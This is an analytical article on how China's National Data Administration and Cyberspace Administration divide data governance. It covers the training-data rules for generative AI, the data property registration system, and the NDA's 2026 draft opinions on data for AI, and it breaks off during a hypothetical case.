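# How China's National Data Administration and Cyberspace Administration Divide the Governance of Data

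## The two agencies and the duties each received in 2023

Two national bodies share the governance of data in China. The National Data Administration (NDA), which opened in October 2023, handles data as an economic resource. It plans the digital economy, builds markets in which companies can trade data, and pushes government departments to share what they hold. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator. It writes most of the country's rules on data security and personal information, and it can fine companies that break them. Before 2023 the CAC also did much of the work of promoting the digital economy. A government reorganisation that March took away part of that work but left the CAC's security powers unchanged. This division is harder to apply when a dataset concerns both bodies, for instance when a developer wants to train an AI model on it or a company wants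 to send it abroad.

### Rank, parents and names

The CAC is one organisation with two names, both in daily use. It is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the permanent staff of a Communist Party commission, and also an office of the State Council, China's cabinet. NPC Observer's *State Council aka Central People's Government* (2023), a chart of the cabinet's organs, marks the two as the same body. Binding rules on data security carry the state name. The CAC used its Party name when it joined the NDA and two ministries in a national survey of data holdings in early 2024, according to the Chongqing Economic and Information Commission's *关于组织开展全国数据资源调查的通知* (2024), a notice to local companies.

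The NDA ranks lower, among the "national administrations" that a ministry or commission manages, according to NPC Observer's chart. It is managed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, which also manages the energy and grain reserve administrations. Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* describes the agency as vice-ministerial and lists five internal departments, none with security in its title: general affairs, policy and planning, data resources, the digital economy, and digital technology and infrastructure. Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023), the official report of the agency's opening on 25 October 2023, likewise mentions only planning, infrastructure and the sharing and use of data. Liu Liehong headed the agency in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's data regulator plans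 standards for embodied AI* (2026).

A Chinese agency cannot normally give orders to another at or above its own rank, so if the NDA wants a security rule loosened, it has to persuade the CAC or get the NDRC or the State Council to do so.

### The three laws

Three statutes underlie most of what follows. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 June 2017, put security duties on network operators and limited how operators of key infrastructure could send data abroad (Networks Asia, *New China Cybersecurity Law comes with data protection fangs*). The legislature amended it in October 2025. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers any record of information, electronic or not. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people.

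Personal information means information about an identified or identifiable person. It excludes properly anonymised data, and *苏州市数据条例* (2022), the Suzhou Municipal People's Congress' city data regulations, makes the same exclusion. Important data is a separate category and need not concern individuals. It is data from a particular field, group or region, or above a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. A detailed map or a record of power flows might qualify. Ministries and regions draw up the catalogues of important data for their own fields, so neither the CAC nor the NDA decides alone what is on them.

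All three laws already gave the CAC a coordinating role two years before the NDA existed. Chen (2025), in the practitioner's guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describes a system with no centralised regulator, in which the CAC does the overall planning while the police, the industry ministry and other sector regulators enforce the law in their own fields. The Data Security Law also covers development. In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2021), Article 13 commits the state to promoting security through development and development through security, and Article 19 commits it to cultivating a market for data transactions. Article 19 did not specify who would build that market, and the 2023 reorganisation gave the task to the NDA.

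### Nine duties

The plan transferred five duties from the CAC's Party office and four from the NDRC to the NDA. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) sets them out in Chinese and English.

| From the CAC's Party office | From the NDRC |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting the programme for a "Digital China" | Planning the growth of the digital economy |
| Coordinating the use of digital technology in public services and social governance | Carrying out the national big data strategy |
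| Coordinating the building of smart cities | Building the basic institutions for data as a factor of production |
| Coordinating the development, use and sharing of important national information resources | Planning and building digital infrastructure |
| Connecting information resources across industries and departments | |

A "factor of production" is an economic input like land, labour or capital, and Chinese policy has added data to that list. "Development and use" (开发利用) is the official phrase for collecting, sharing, trading and exploiting data. DigiChina's translators note that the Chinese word for development suggests exploiting a natural resource. The "important national information resources" in the fourth duty in the left column are holdings the government wants people to use, such as public registers. They are different from the "important data" of the security laws, and responsibility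 for protecting important data did not change in 2023.

The last duty in that column now has its own regulation. Rules on sharing data between government departments took effect in August 2025, and the head of the NDA's data resources department helped explain them to the public, according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*.

Xiao Jie (2023), secretary-general of the State Council, presented the plan to the legislature on 7 March. According to the official explanation, *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*, the new agency was to be set up on the condition that the existing division of work stayed broadly stable in data security, industry regulators' supervision of data, "informatisation" (the spread of digital technology through government and society) and digital government. Within that limit, the state would bring duties over the sharing and use of data "relatively" together.

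The "broadly stable" condition evidently allowed limited changes, since the plan moved some informatisation duties even though informatisation is one of the four fields the condition covers. The nine listed duties may not be all that moved, because in the Chinese text the list of duties taken from each body ends with 等 ("and others"). Together, the condition and the list still make a persuasive case for continuity, because all nine duties concern planning, building or sharing, and none concerns security, privacy or exports.

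### What observers expected

The nine duties do not include control over cross-border data transfers or the rules on collecting personal information. Hengesbaugh (2023), of the law firm Baker McKenzie, nevertheless read the plan as consolidating China's data protection functions in a single bureau that would probably control both. Foreign companies had reason to hope for this, given how many agencies they had to deal with, but the explanation suggests the opposite. *National Data Administration key to data security and development* (2023), published by China Daily in October, went further and credited the new agency with the power to enact laws on data security, which the plan does not grant either.

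The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau* gave a much more accurate account, describing an attempt to separate the economic side of data governance from the security side, with the Cyberspace Administration still in charge of cybersecurity reviews and cross-border transfers. Lawyers at Covington agreed in Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023) that security and personal information would probably stay outside the new agency's remit, and warned that companies would face one more regulator.

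In *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, Xu (2023) called the CAC and the NDA two wings of one system but thought the boundary between them was unclear. Xu expected the two to issue policies jointly and the NDA to take over some security tasks. Within a year, the NDA had issued its "Data Elements ×" plan, a programme for using data in twelve fields from farming to finance, jointly with the CAC's Party office and fifteen other bodies (National Data Administration, *国家数据局等17部门联合印发《"数据要素×"三年行动计划（2024—2026年）》*). The NDA has taken over security tasks on a much smaller scale.

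### How later law fixed the split

The Network Data Security Management Regulations (the Network Data Regulations), in force since 1 January 2025, set out most clearly what each agency does. The CAC had published a first draft in November 2021, nearly two years before the NDA opened, so the final version had to account for the new agency.

Article 47 of the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024) divides responsibility for network data security among several bodies. The CAC coordinates network data security and its supervision. The police and the state security authorities supervise within their own remits. The "national data management department", which can only mean the NDA, performs "corresponding" security duties in the data management work it carries out. Every region and department is responsible for the security of the data it collects and produces.

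The sentence on the NDA can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the agency must keep its own platforms and projects secure, which adds little to the duty every department already has. On the broad reading, it might have to attend to security across the data markets it builds. Even then, its duty would be tied to its own work, while the CAC's covers data security as a whole.

The penalty articles point the same way:

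- Article 55 covers, among other things, consent to the use of personal information, automated data collection and the security of training data for generative AI. Cyberspace, telecoms and police authorities can order corrections and, in serious cases, fine a company up to 1 million yuan.
- Article 56 punishes companies that skip a required national security review. It adds the state security authorities to the list, and the maximum fine is 10 million yuan.
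- Article 57 covers several duties of those who handle important data, with fines of up to 2 million yuan.

None of these lists names the data department. Each list ends with "and others" (等), so the wording does not strictly exclude the NDA, and Article 58 leaves remaining breaches to unnamed "relevant departments" under the three laws. But the drafters had given the agency a paragraph in Article 47, and they chose to name other authorities here.

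On 18 June 2026, the government published measures on network data security risk assessment, which now require anyone who handles important data to assess the risks every year. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that they must send the report within 20 working days to their sector regulator or, if none is clearly responsible, to the provincial or national cyberspace authority. The reports describe how companies hold, share and pass on their most sensitive data, so the NDA would have been a natural recipient if it were gaining a general role in security.

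The CAC's director, the minister of industry and information technology, and the minister of public security signed the order, which is reproduced in Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026). Neither the NDA nor its parent, the NDRC, signed. According to the CAC's summary in Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026), the CAC collects the reports and shares them with the telecoms, police and state security authorities, among others. The summary does not mention the data department. The December 2025 draft was the CAC's alone, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026), so the two ministries, both enforcers, joined between the draft and the final text.

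### Can the NDA punish anyone?

The data market is the most likely place to find such a power. Article 33 of the Data Security Law requires data brokers to make sellers explain where their data came from, to check the identity of both parties and to keep records. Under Article 47 of the same law (not the Article 47 cited above), a broker that fails to do so loses its unlawful gains and faces a fine of up to ten times that amount. The law assigns enforcement to "relevant departments in charge". A later rule could give the NDA this role, which would suit it well, but the law predates the agency and does not name it.

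Elsewhere the NDA relies on outside authority. Its *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rulebook for a national data survey, bases the duty to answer truthfully on the Statistics Law, and the National Bureau of Statistics approved it. The national data infrastructure guidelines, which the NDA issued with the NDRC and the industry ministry, aim to make much of the country's data searchable in a single catalogue by 2029. CSET's translation, *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, notes that the guidelines do not identify a ministry to implement or enforce the scheme.

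Practising lawyers describe the NDA in similar terms. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the police can inspect companies and detain suspects, the industry ministry inspects and imposes penalties, and the CAC usually prefers informal inquiries, private talks and orders to fix a problem, though it occasionally imposes a formal penalty. They list the NDA last and attribute only development tasks to it. This does not prove that the NDA has no sanctions, but it suggests that companies have little reason to fear one and that the agency's influence comes from plans, standards, pilot projects and its access to the NDRC.

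### The same pattern in the provinces

Local data bureaus are older than the national one. Xu counts 18 provincial bureaus set up since 2015, and the 2023 reform gave local governments until the end of 2024 to complete their reorganisations. The local arrangements largely copy the central government's. For example, a draft regulation from Gansu's provincial government has the provincial data department plan and coordinate data work, while the cyberspace office, the police and others act within their own duties. The data bureau and the cyberspace office therefore do not report to each other.

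The boundary is less clear in the details. The Nanjing Data Bureau's *2026年度南京市数据局部门预算公开* (2026) lists functions that closely follow the NDA's but include promoting the classification and grading of data resources, which is also the basis of the protection system in the Data Security Law. A bureau that sorts data for use will therefore be making judgments that matter to a security regulator. The Ministry of Transport's *交通运输数据安全管理办法* (2026), data security rules for the transport sector, direct provincial transport departments to cooperate with the data management department as well as with the cyberspace office, the police and state security. Local data bureaus thus have a role in security work, at least in transport, as one of several partners.

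### For and against separate bodies

The best argument for the split is that each goal, securing data and promoting its use, now has an organisation whose officials answer for it. Xu argues that the CAC was overloaded with security work and had little capacity left to promote the data economy. A security regulator is also biased towards caution, since it takes the blame for leaks and gets little credit when data is put to good use. The China Project gives an example: after the Data Security Law took effect, Chinese suppliers of metals for electronics became reluctant to share information with foreign customers, who then struggled to plan production and comply with environmental rules. On this view, the NDRC is a better home for the promotional work because it has more experience with economic policy. A national body could also restrain local governments, which had opened dozens of competing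 data exchanges when a few large ones would have worked better.

The advocates are not quite as single-minded as this argument implies. Between the draft and the final version of the 2026 risk assessment measures, the CAC and its co-signatories doubled the time for filing reports from 10 working days to 20, dropped a compulsory template, and made requiring outside assessors in certain cases optional instead of mandatory. A security regulator can evidently consider business costs without transferring its powers to another body.

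One argument against the split is that it increased the number of regulators. Xu estimated that about fifteen government bodies were involved in data governance before the reform, which added one and removed none. China could have merged the security functions into a single data regulator, which The China Project thought would have been a far more sweeping change. To limit the overlap, Article 52 of the Network Data Regulations requires supervisors to coordinate and to avoid duplicate inspections and repeated assessments of companies. This may reduce paperwork, but several authorities can still reach different conclusions about the same data.

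The more serious difficulty is that the NDA can encourage companies to trade data but cannot protect them from punishment if a sale breaks the rules. If a company sells a dataset through an exchange that the NDA supports, and the dataset turns out to contain personal information that people never agreed to share, the CAC or the police can still punish the seller. Article 59 of the Network Data Regulations allows lighter punishment, or none, for a company that limits the harm, for a minor breach that it corrects promptly before any harm results, and for a first offence with slight consequences. The article does not list encouragement from the data department as a reason for leniency.

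## The CAC's rules on what data may train a generative AI model

A company that wants to train a public chatbot in China has to satisfy the CAC's rules on where its data comes from. The main ones are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which the CAC issued with six other bodies on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The signatories in the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), are the CAC's director and the heads of the NDRC, four ministries (education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security) and the broadcasting administration. The NDA had no part in the measures because it did not open until October 2023, but its parent body, the NDRC, signed them.

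### Scope and aims

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there (AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A bank that trains a model for its own staff is therefore outside the Interim Measures, though the PIPL and the Data Security Law still apply. The exemption presumably ends when a laboratory opens its model to the public, so a developer with commercial plans has good reason to keep records of its data from the start.

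The text also has a development aim. Article 6 commits the state to setting up public platforms for training data, opening public data "by type and grade", and expanding the supply of high-quality public training data. Much of this became the NDA's work within months. The CAC's draft of 11 April 2023, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, already gave "healthy development" as a purpose in its first article, so the aim was not entirely a late concession to the NDRC. The final version went further, and the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found it more tolerant of immature services than the draft and more concerned with encouraging innovation.

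### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 contains the rules on training data. They apply both to pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of material, and to the later training that refines the model.

**Lawful sources.** Providers must use data and foundation models with lawful sources. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore has to consider that model's origin too, but the article does not specify how far back the company must look or whether a developer may scrape public web pages. Article 18 of the Network Data Regulations (*Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, English version by Sabio, 2024) requires anyone who collects data with automated tools to assess the effect on the services they visit, and forbids them to break into networks or disrupt them. If a scraper collects personal information unavoidably or without the necessary consent, Article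 24 requires the company to delete or anonymise it. If that is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect the information, which rules out training on it. These articles make sense only if some scraping is lawful, but they do not establish that a developer may train on whatever it has lawfully collected.

**Intellectual property.** Providers must not infringe rights that others lawfully hold. This rule doesn't settle whether copying a book into a training set infringes its copyright, which is the question that matters most to publishers. *生成式人工智能语料训练的知识产权监管制度* (Jiang and Lin, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Library, concludes that training does create a risk of infringement. It proposes adding a flexible "fair use" exception for generative AI to copyright law, along with a standard licensing scheme to reduce the cost of getting permission. The proposal for a new exception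 suggests that existing law does not clearly allow training.

To train a model on personal information, providers need the person's consent or another basis in law or administrative regulations. A company can get consent from its own users, but getting it from the millions of people whose names appear on scraped pages is close to impossible. The PIPL allows companies to process information that people have already made public, within a reasonable scope, but the Interim Measures do not settle whether training a commercial model is within that scope.

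**Quality.** Providers must take effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The article sets no way to measure these qualities, and it requires providers to make an effort rather than achieve a particular result. These aims can also conflict with the content rules described below. For example, posts from foreign forums add diversity but are more likely to contain political material that a Chinese provider has to remove.

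The last item adds the other requirements of the three data laws and the "relevant departments in charge", so other regulators can impose new conditions without amending the Interim Measures.

Since January 2025, Article 19 of the Network Data Regulations has also required providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security management of their training data and take effective measures against risks. The article is a single sentence and defines nothing further. It ranks above the Interim Measures because the State Council issued it, and a serious breach can bring one of the fines described earlier. The Interim Measures mostly borrow their penalties from other laws. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, if a provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

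### Filing and inspection

Regulators check compliance mainly when a provider launches a service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the cyberspace authorities.

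By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local cyberspace offices, which is for products that call a model someone else has already filed, for example through an API (a programming interface). Registrations grew faster than filings, with 224 added in the same two months. A small company can therefore avoid most questions about training data by building on a filed model.

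Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, inspectors can also later require a provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. They must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. Article 16 lists development and reform departments among the bodies that manage generative AI services within their own duties, which may give the NDRC a role, but it does not mention the NDA separately.

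### How a data source passes or fails

The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, sets the numerical thresholds that these rules lack. In February 2024 it published a technical document, TC260-003, that set detailed procedures for training data and model output and named more than 30 safety risks, as CSET's translators note. Under TC260-003, a provider was not supposed to use a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or "unhealthy".

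The national standard GB/T 45654 built on that document and kept the threshold. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. But providers have a strong reason to follow it, because its stated purposes include supporting the filing and registration of services. The listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, and institutes linked to the police and the NDRC, but not the NDA.

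A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. The provider tests a random sample before collecting anything and tests another sample of what it has collected. "Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 kinds of risk in four groups:

- content contrary to "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image
- discrimination
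- commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and personal information

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on posts from a Chinese discussion forum. It samples 1,000 posts and finds problems in 42 (4.2%), so it may collect the forum's posts. It then samples 1,000 of the downloaded posts and finds problems in 57 (5.7%), so it may not train on any of them, including the clean ones.

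If the second sample had contained 46 bad posts, the forum would have passed at 4.6%, but the developer would still have had to filter it, because the standard's reference method for checking training data as a whole is stricter than the test for a single source. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images and so on), and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% must be clean. An unfiltered training set made up only of this forum would have about 184 bad items in a manual sample of 4,000, above the maximum of 160. The developer would have to remove more than half of the bad posts to pass the software check.

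The standard sets no minimum sample size for the source test, which weakens it. If 6% of a forum's posts are bad, a random sample of only 100 will contain five or fewer bad ones about 44% of the time, and the forum will pass. An assessor who later reviews a tenth of the provider's records would see a correctly completed test.

The standard also sets out what records a provider needs for each kind of data and how an assessor might check them:

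| Kind of data | What the provider needs | Suggested check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or separate authorisation | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Data the provider collected itself, including by scraping | Collection records, and nothing that others have expressly barred from collection | At least 1,000 items for records, and 100 of those for barred material |
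| Purchased data | A valid contract, the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, and a review of both | At least 10% of transactions |
| User input | A record of the user's authorisation | At least 10% of the input, or 1,000 items |

Every sampled item has to comply. The second row comes closest to a working rule on scraping. Providers may not collect pages that a website has closed to crawlers through the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which uses a file to list the pages crawlers should not visit. This implies that they may collect other pages, though a recommended standard cannot override a statute that forbids it. The third row matters for the data trade that the NDA promotes, because a provider may not train on a dataset if the seller cannot document its source.

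The standard sets procedures for handling copyright but does not settle what the law allows. Providers must put someone in charge of intellectual property, open a channel for complaints and avoid infringement. A companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652 (2025), took effect on the same day and is more restrictive. Under it, providers should not use data that poses a risk of infringement, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. Read literally, that could exclude most recent books and journalism while the law remains unclear. I doubt that developers read it that way, and CSET's editors question how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

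### Conversations with AI companions

The CAC has since written more specific rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. It published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, jointly with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July.

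Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main requirements for training data in Article 11: providers must use lawful sources that conform to socialist core values, clean and label the data, make it more diverse, check the safety of synthetic data (data generated by AI) and carry out regular inspections. They must also give the provincial cyberspace office a safety assessment that covers how they handle training data, both before launch and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

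The drafters loosened several of these rules. The December draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), called for datasets that reflect China's "excellent traditional culture" and for sources that are traceable as well as lawful. The final article on training data omits the culture and traceability requirements. In a larger change, the final measures narrowed a ban on training on any user interaction data without the user's separate consent, unless other law allowed it. Article 16, in the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies the ban only to interaction data that is sensitive personal information, such as details of health, religion or finances.

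This gives developers more data, but perhaps less than it first appears. People tell companion apps about their illnesses, debts and beliefs, often in the middle of ordinary chat, so a provider must either reliably separate the sensitive passages or ask for consent to use the whole conversation. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, recommends a stricter course in an interview with Legal Daily that Xinhua republished as *"机械陪伴者"如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). In Zhang's view, companies should tell users prominently and separately that they want personal data for training and obtain consent, rather than rely on a general clause in the terms of service. The standard for generative AI services as a whole is milder. It requires an easy way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen, while providers "should" have a record of authorisation.

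Two additions to the final text bring these rules closer to the NDA's side of government. Under Article 16, providers must now implement "data property rights" systems in accordance with the law. The term comes from the policy on data markets and was absent from the draft. The development and reform departments are also now among the authorities that can summon a provider's managers over a serious risk and handle violations under existing laws. They cannot impose the measures' own fines, a power given to the cyberspace, industry and police authorities.

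### Should regulators check the data or the model's answers?

Critics of these rules argue that controls on inputs shrink the supply of training data. In the forum example, the source test can discard a large amount of usable text because of a small share of bad text. Developers must also test and keep records for every source, which costs a small developer proportionally more than it costs Baidu. And a model may need to train on harmful material to learn to avoid it. The CAC partly accepts this, since the rules on AI companions recommend negative sampling and adversarial training, which use bad examples or hostile prompts to make a model safer.

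In 2025 Lin Tao proposed being lenient on inputs and strict on outputs. This is attractive because users see only a model's answers, so regulators could concentrate on those and let developers train on more data. Current practice arguably leans the other way. GB/T 45654 requires 96% or 98% of training data to be clean but only 90% of a model's unfiltered answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the training data is sampled at random while the answers respond to questions written to cover the listed risks. Still, the output test could be stricter.

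The proposal is weak on privacy. A person whose medical history goes into a training set without consent has lost control of it even if the model never repeats it, and an output test of a few thousand questions is unlikely to reveal whether the model would repeat it. Chinese law also regulates the collection and use of personal information regardless of what a model outputs, so the CAC could not remove the requirement for a legal basis by relaxing its own measures.

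The copyright objection is more open to compromise. Authors want to be paid for the use of their work, and they would not be paid under a filter that only stops a model from reproducing their sentences. Jiang and Lin's proposal to combine a flexible exception with standard licences would let developers use more material while still giving authors a way to be paid. But it would require a change to copyright law, which neither the CAC nor the NDA can make.

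Political control of content is probably the hardest obstacle to relaxing the CAC's rules on training data. CSET's translation of the draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A government with that aim has reason to keep such criticism out of the training data as well as the model's answers, because users keep finding ways around output filters. If the CAC relaxes its input rules, it will probably start with material that has little political content, such as scientific papers or industrial records.

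## The NDA's data market and its draft rules on data for AI

The NDA wants companies to sell data to AI developers. Data is awkward to trade because a seller can keep using a copy, a buyer often can't tell where a dataset came from, and the people it describes may have rights over it. The NDA's solution is a set of limited property rights, backed by certificates that show who holds them. In November 2026 it proposed rules on data for AI that rely largely on this system.

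### Three rights and a certificate

Under Chinese policy, data has no single owner. The NDA's draft registration guidelines of 3 April 2026, translated in National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026), define three rights:

- The right to hold data means keeping lawfully obtained data, or having someone else keep it.
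- The right to use data means using it in one's own business and making new data from it.
- The right to operate data means supplying it to others, for example by selling or licensing it or pledging it as security.

A company can have one of these rights without the others, and several companies can have the same right in the same data. A factory might have all three rights in its machine records, while a maintenance firm has only the right to use them. Training a model on data requires the right to use it, and selling a training set requires the right to operate.

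The guidelines are stricter about scraped data. A company that lawfully scrapes public pages may register the rights to hold and use what it collects, but it may register the right to operate only for products that do not substantially replace the source's. A copy of a restaurant review site would presumably fail this test, while a statistical analysis of the reviews might pass.

Registration is voluntary. The applicant submits a description of the data, a sample and evidence of its source to a registration agency, which the NDA selects from candidates that the provinces recommend. The agency normally has ten working days for its review, plus five for public objections. A certificate lasts up to five years and can serve as proof of rights in sales, financing and disputes. It gives the holder no new power to stop others from using the data, as National Law Review points out, but it may help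 a company borrow against its data.

If the data includes personal information, the agency must check that the applicant obtained it in line with the PIPL, and must refuse data from an unlawful source. A body under the NDA's supervision would therefore judge compliance with a law that the CAC enforces. The check would be fairly light, because the agency reads documents and a sample of the data. It could confirm that a call centre has a consent clause, but could hardly confirm that callers heard it.

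The certificate is also supposed to reduce repeated checks, because data exchanges and other intermediaries would have to accept it and could not review the same data again without good reason. This would save time, but an agency's mistake could affect every later sale. An exchange could reasonably argue that the Data Security Law still requires it to ask sellers about their sources. The NDA also encourages companies to use model contracts and to specify which rights are being transferred and what the buyer may do with the data. This is optional, so some contracts will not mention AI training.

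### The supply of industry datasets

The NDA's plan for high-quality industry datasets, dated 3 June 2026, is meant to supply this market with datasets to trade. It covers fields from farming and health care to self-driving cars, and it encourages companies to list datasets on exchanges, offer subscriptions or swap data for access to models. The NDA issued it alone and addressed it to provincial data departments, whereas the CAC's Party office had co-signed the "Data Elements ×" plan two years earlier.

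Point 15 of the April draft, in CSET's translation of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), called for wider fair use under copyright and a "flexible regulatory system" for AI training. In the final plan, the NDA dropped both phrases and instead promised to improve the rules on training data, promote the "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and work out how to authorise their use and share the income. It also added a mechanism for moving datasets across borders. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) took the revision as a sign that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property in AI data. That seems right, since the NDA does not control those rules and had little basis for promising to loosen them.

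In another deletion, which attracted less notice, the final text dropped the draft's warning to regions that want to build data-labelling zones against blindly following the trend and duplicating low-level work. It tells them only to proceed in an orderly way that suits local conditions.

That warning would have been useful, because the official totals are growing fast. At the end of June 2026, China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets totaling more than 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The volume had grown by more than 60% in three months. By August, the NDA was reporting over 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes, according to IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026).

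These figures are a poor guide to how useful the data is. The June totals imply an average of about 13 terabytes per dataset. That would be roughly 4 trillion characters of plain Chinese text, so most of the volume is almost certainly video, images, sensor readings and scientific data. An hour of high-resolution factory video adds far more to the total than a carefully checked set of medical questions, even if the questions improve a model more. The NDA's definition requires a high-quality dataset to improve model performance, but the totals do not show how many datasets have been tested for this, how many overlap, or how many contain personal information without a proper legal basis.

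These totals also don't measure how much the datasets are used. 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), an article that AI compiled from third-party data, reports that just over 1,700 datasets have been published on the national dataset system since April. If correct, that is about 1.4% of the August total. The other datasets may well be in use inside the companies that built them, but outside buyers would have trouble finding them on the national system. 吴 and 刘 (2026) report in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* that the NDA's stated next step is to make paid use of datasets work commercially, which suggests that paid use is not yet routine.

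The state has also created a large company for this market, China National Data Group, which opened on 20 October 2026 and is the hundredth enterprise under direct central administration. Its funders include the State Council, the three big telecoms operators and two power grid companies, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). The group could bring useful telecoms and electricity data to market. But its general manager, Chen Ronghui, is a former deputy head of the NDA, and the agency's job could become harder if private exchanges come to suspect it of favouring the group.

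Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, gives a less commercial reading of the dataset plan, linking it to social control and national security. The final plan does add "social credit" to the fields it covers, and the national system is meant to connect catalogues while the data stays where it is. A shared catalogue would help both buyers and the government find data.

### The draft opinions of November 2026

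On 26 November 2026 the NDA published draft opinions on data rules for AI, with a comment period of ten days, ending on 6 December. The CAC does not seem to have responded publicly by early December. The twelve points start from the idea that whoever has the right to use data may use it for training and for inference, which means running a trained model. These are the proposals that matter most to a developer:

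| Point | Proposal | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A company may train on data it lawfully collected in its own business | It breaks no law or contract and infringes nobody's rights |
| 4 | If a contract does not specify a purpose, the company may train on the data or supply it to others for training | It breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights |
| 5 | A contractor that processes a client's data may train on it | The client explicitly authorises this, and the contractor respects the law and others' rights |
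| 7 | Reasonable measures against harmful output may reduce or remove a developer's liability | The developer has also followed the relevant laws and regulations |
| 9 | A registration certificate may reduce or remove a buyer's civil or administrative liability | The NDA proposes only to "explore" this |
| 9 | A developer may keep its rights in a model after it discovers a compliance problem in the data | It accepts its legal liability and breaks no law |

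The rule on contracts that don't mention AI training is probably the most generous to developers. It spares them the slow work of renegotiating the many contracts that predate the boom in generative AI. But the text doesn't limit the rule to new contracts, so a seller who priced a dataset for market research may find that the buyer can train a model on it and also pass it to a competitor for the same purpose. Careful sellers will start to write in a ban on training, so the rule would mainly hurt those who signed before they knew they needed one. The rule fits poorly with point 6, which urges AI companies to pay for high-quality data.

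Point 7 would change less than it might seem, because a Chinese court has already used similar reasoning. Dai (2025) reports in *China Monthly Data Protection Update* that in November 2025 a Shanghai court ordered a user to pay 50,000 yuan for training an image model on pictures of a copyrighted "Medusa" character without permission. The court dismissed the claims against the platform, which had reviewed content, responded to takedown notices and removed the model. Because the judgment concerned a model that produced images very similar to the originals, it doesn't settle whether training alone infringes copyright, and neither do the draft opinions. In them, the NDA asks AI companies to share benefits with creators, for instance through free creative tools, which is a poor substitute for a licence fee.

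Point 12 requires all of this to comply strictly with the Data Security Law and the PIPL. The closing paragraph makes the NDA and the NDRC responsible for coordination and does not mention the CAC. The omission is odd because point 9 deals with administrative liability, and the CAC and the police impose most of it in this field. In effect, the NDA is proposing how other agencies should use their discretion.

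### A purchase of recordings without consent

Suppose an AI company buys 200,000 customer-service recordings from a retailer. The retailer has a registration certificate, and the contract does not mention the purpose. The buyer trains a public chatbot on the recordings. It then learns that the retailer had told callers only that it recorded calls to check service quality. Nobody had asked them about selling the recordings or using them to train AI.

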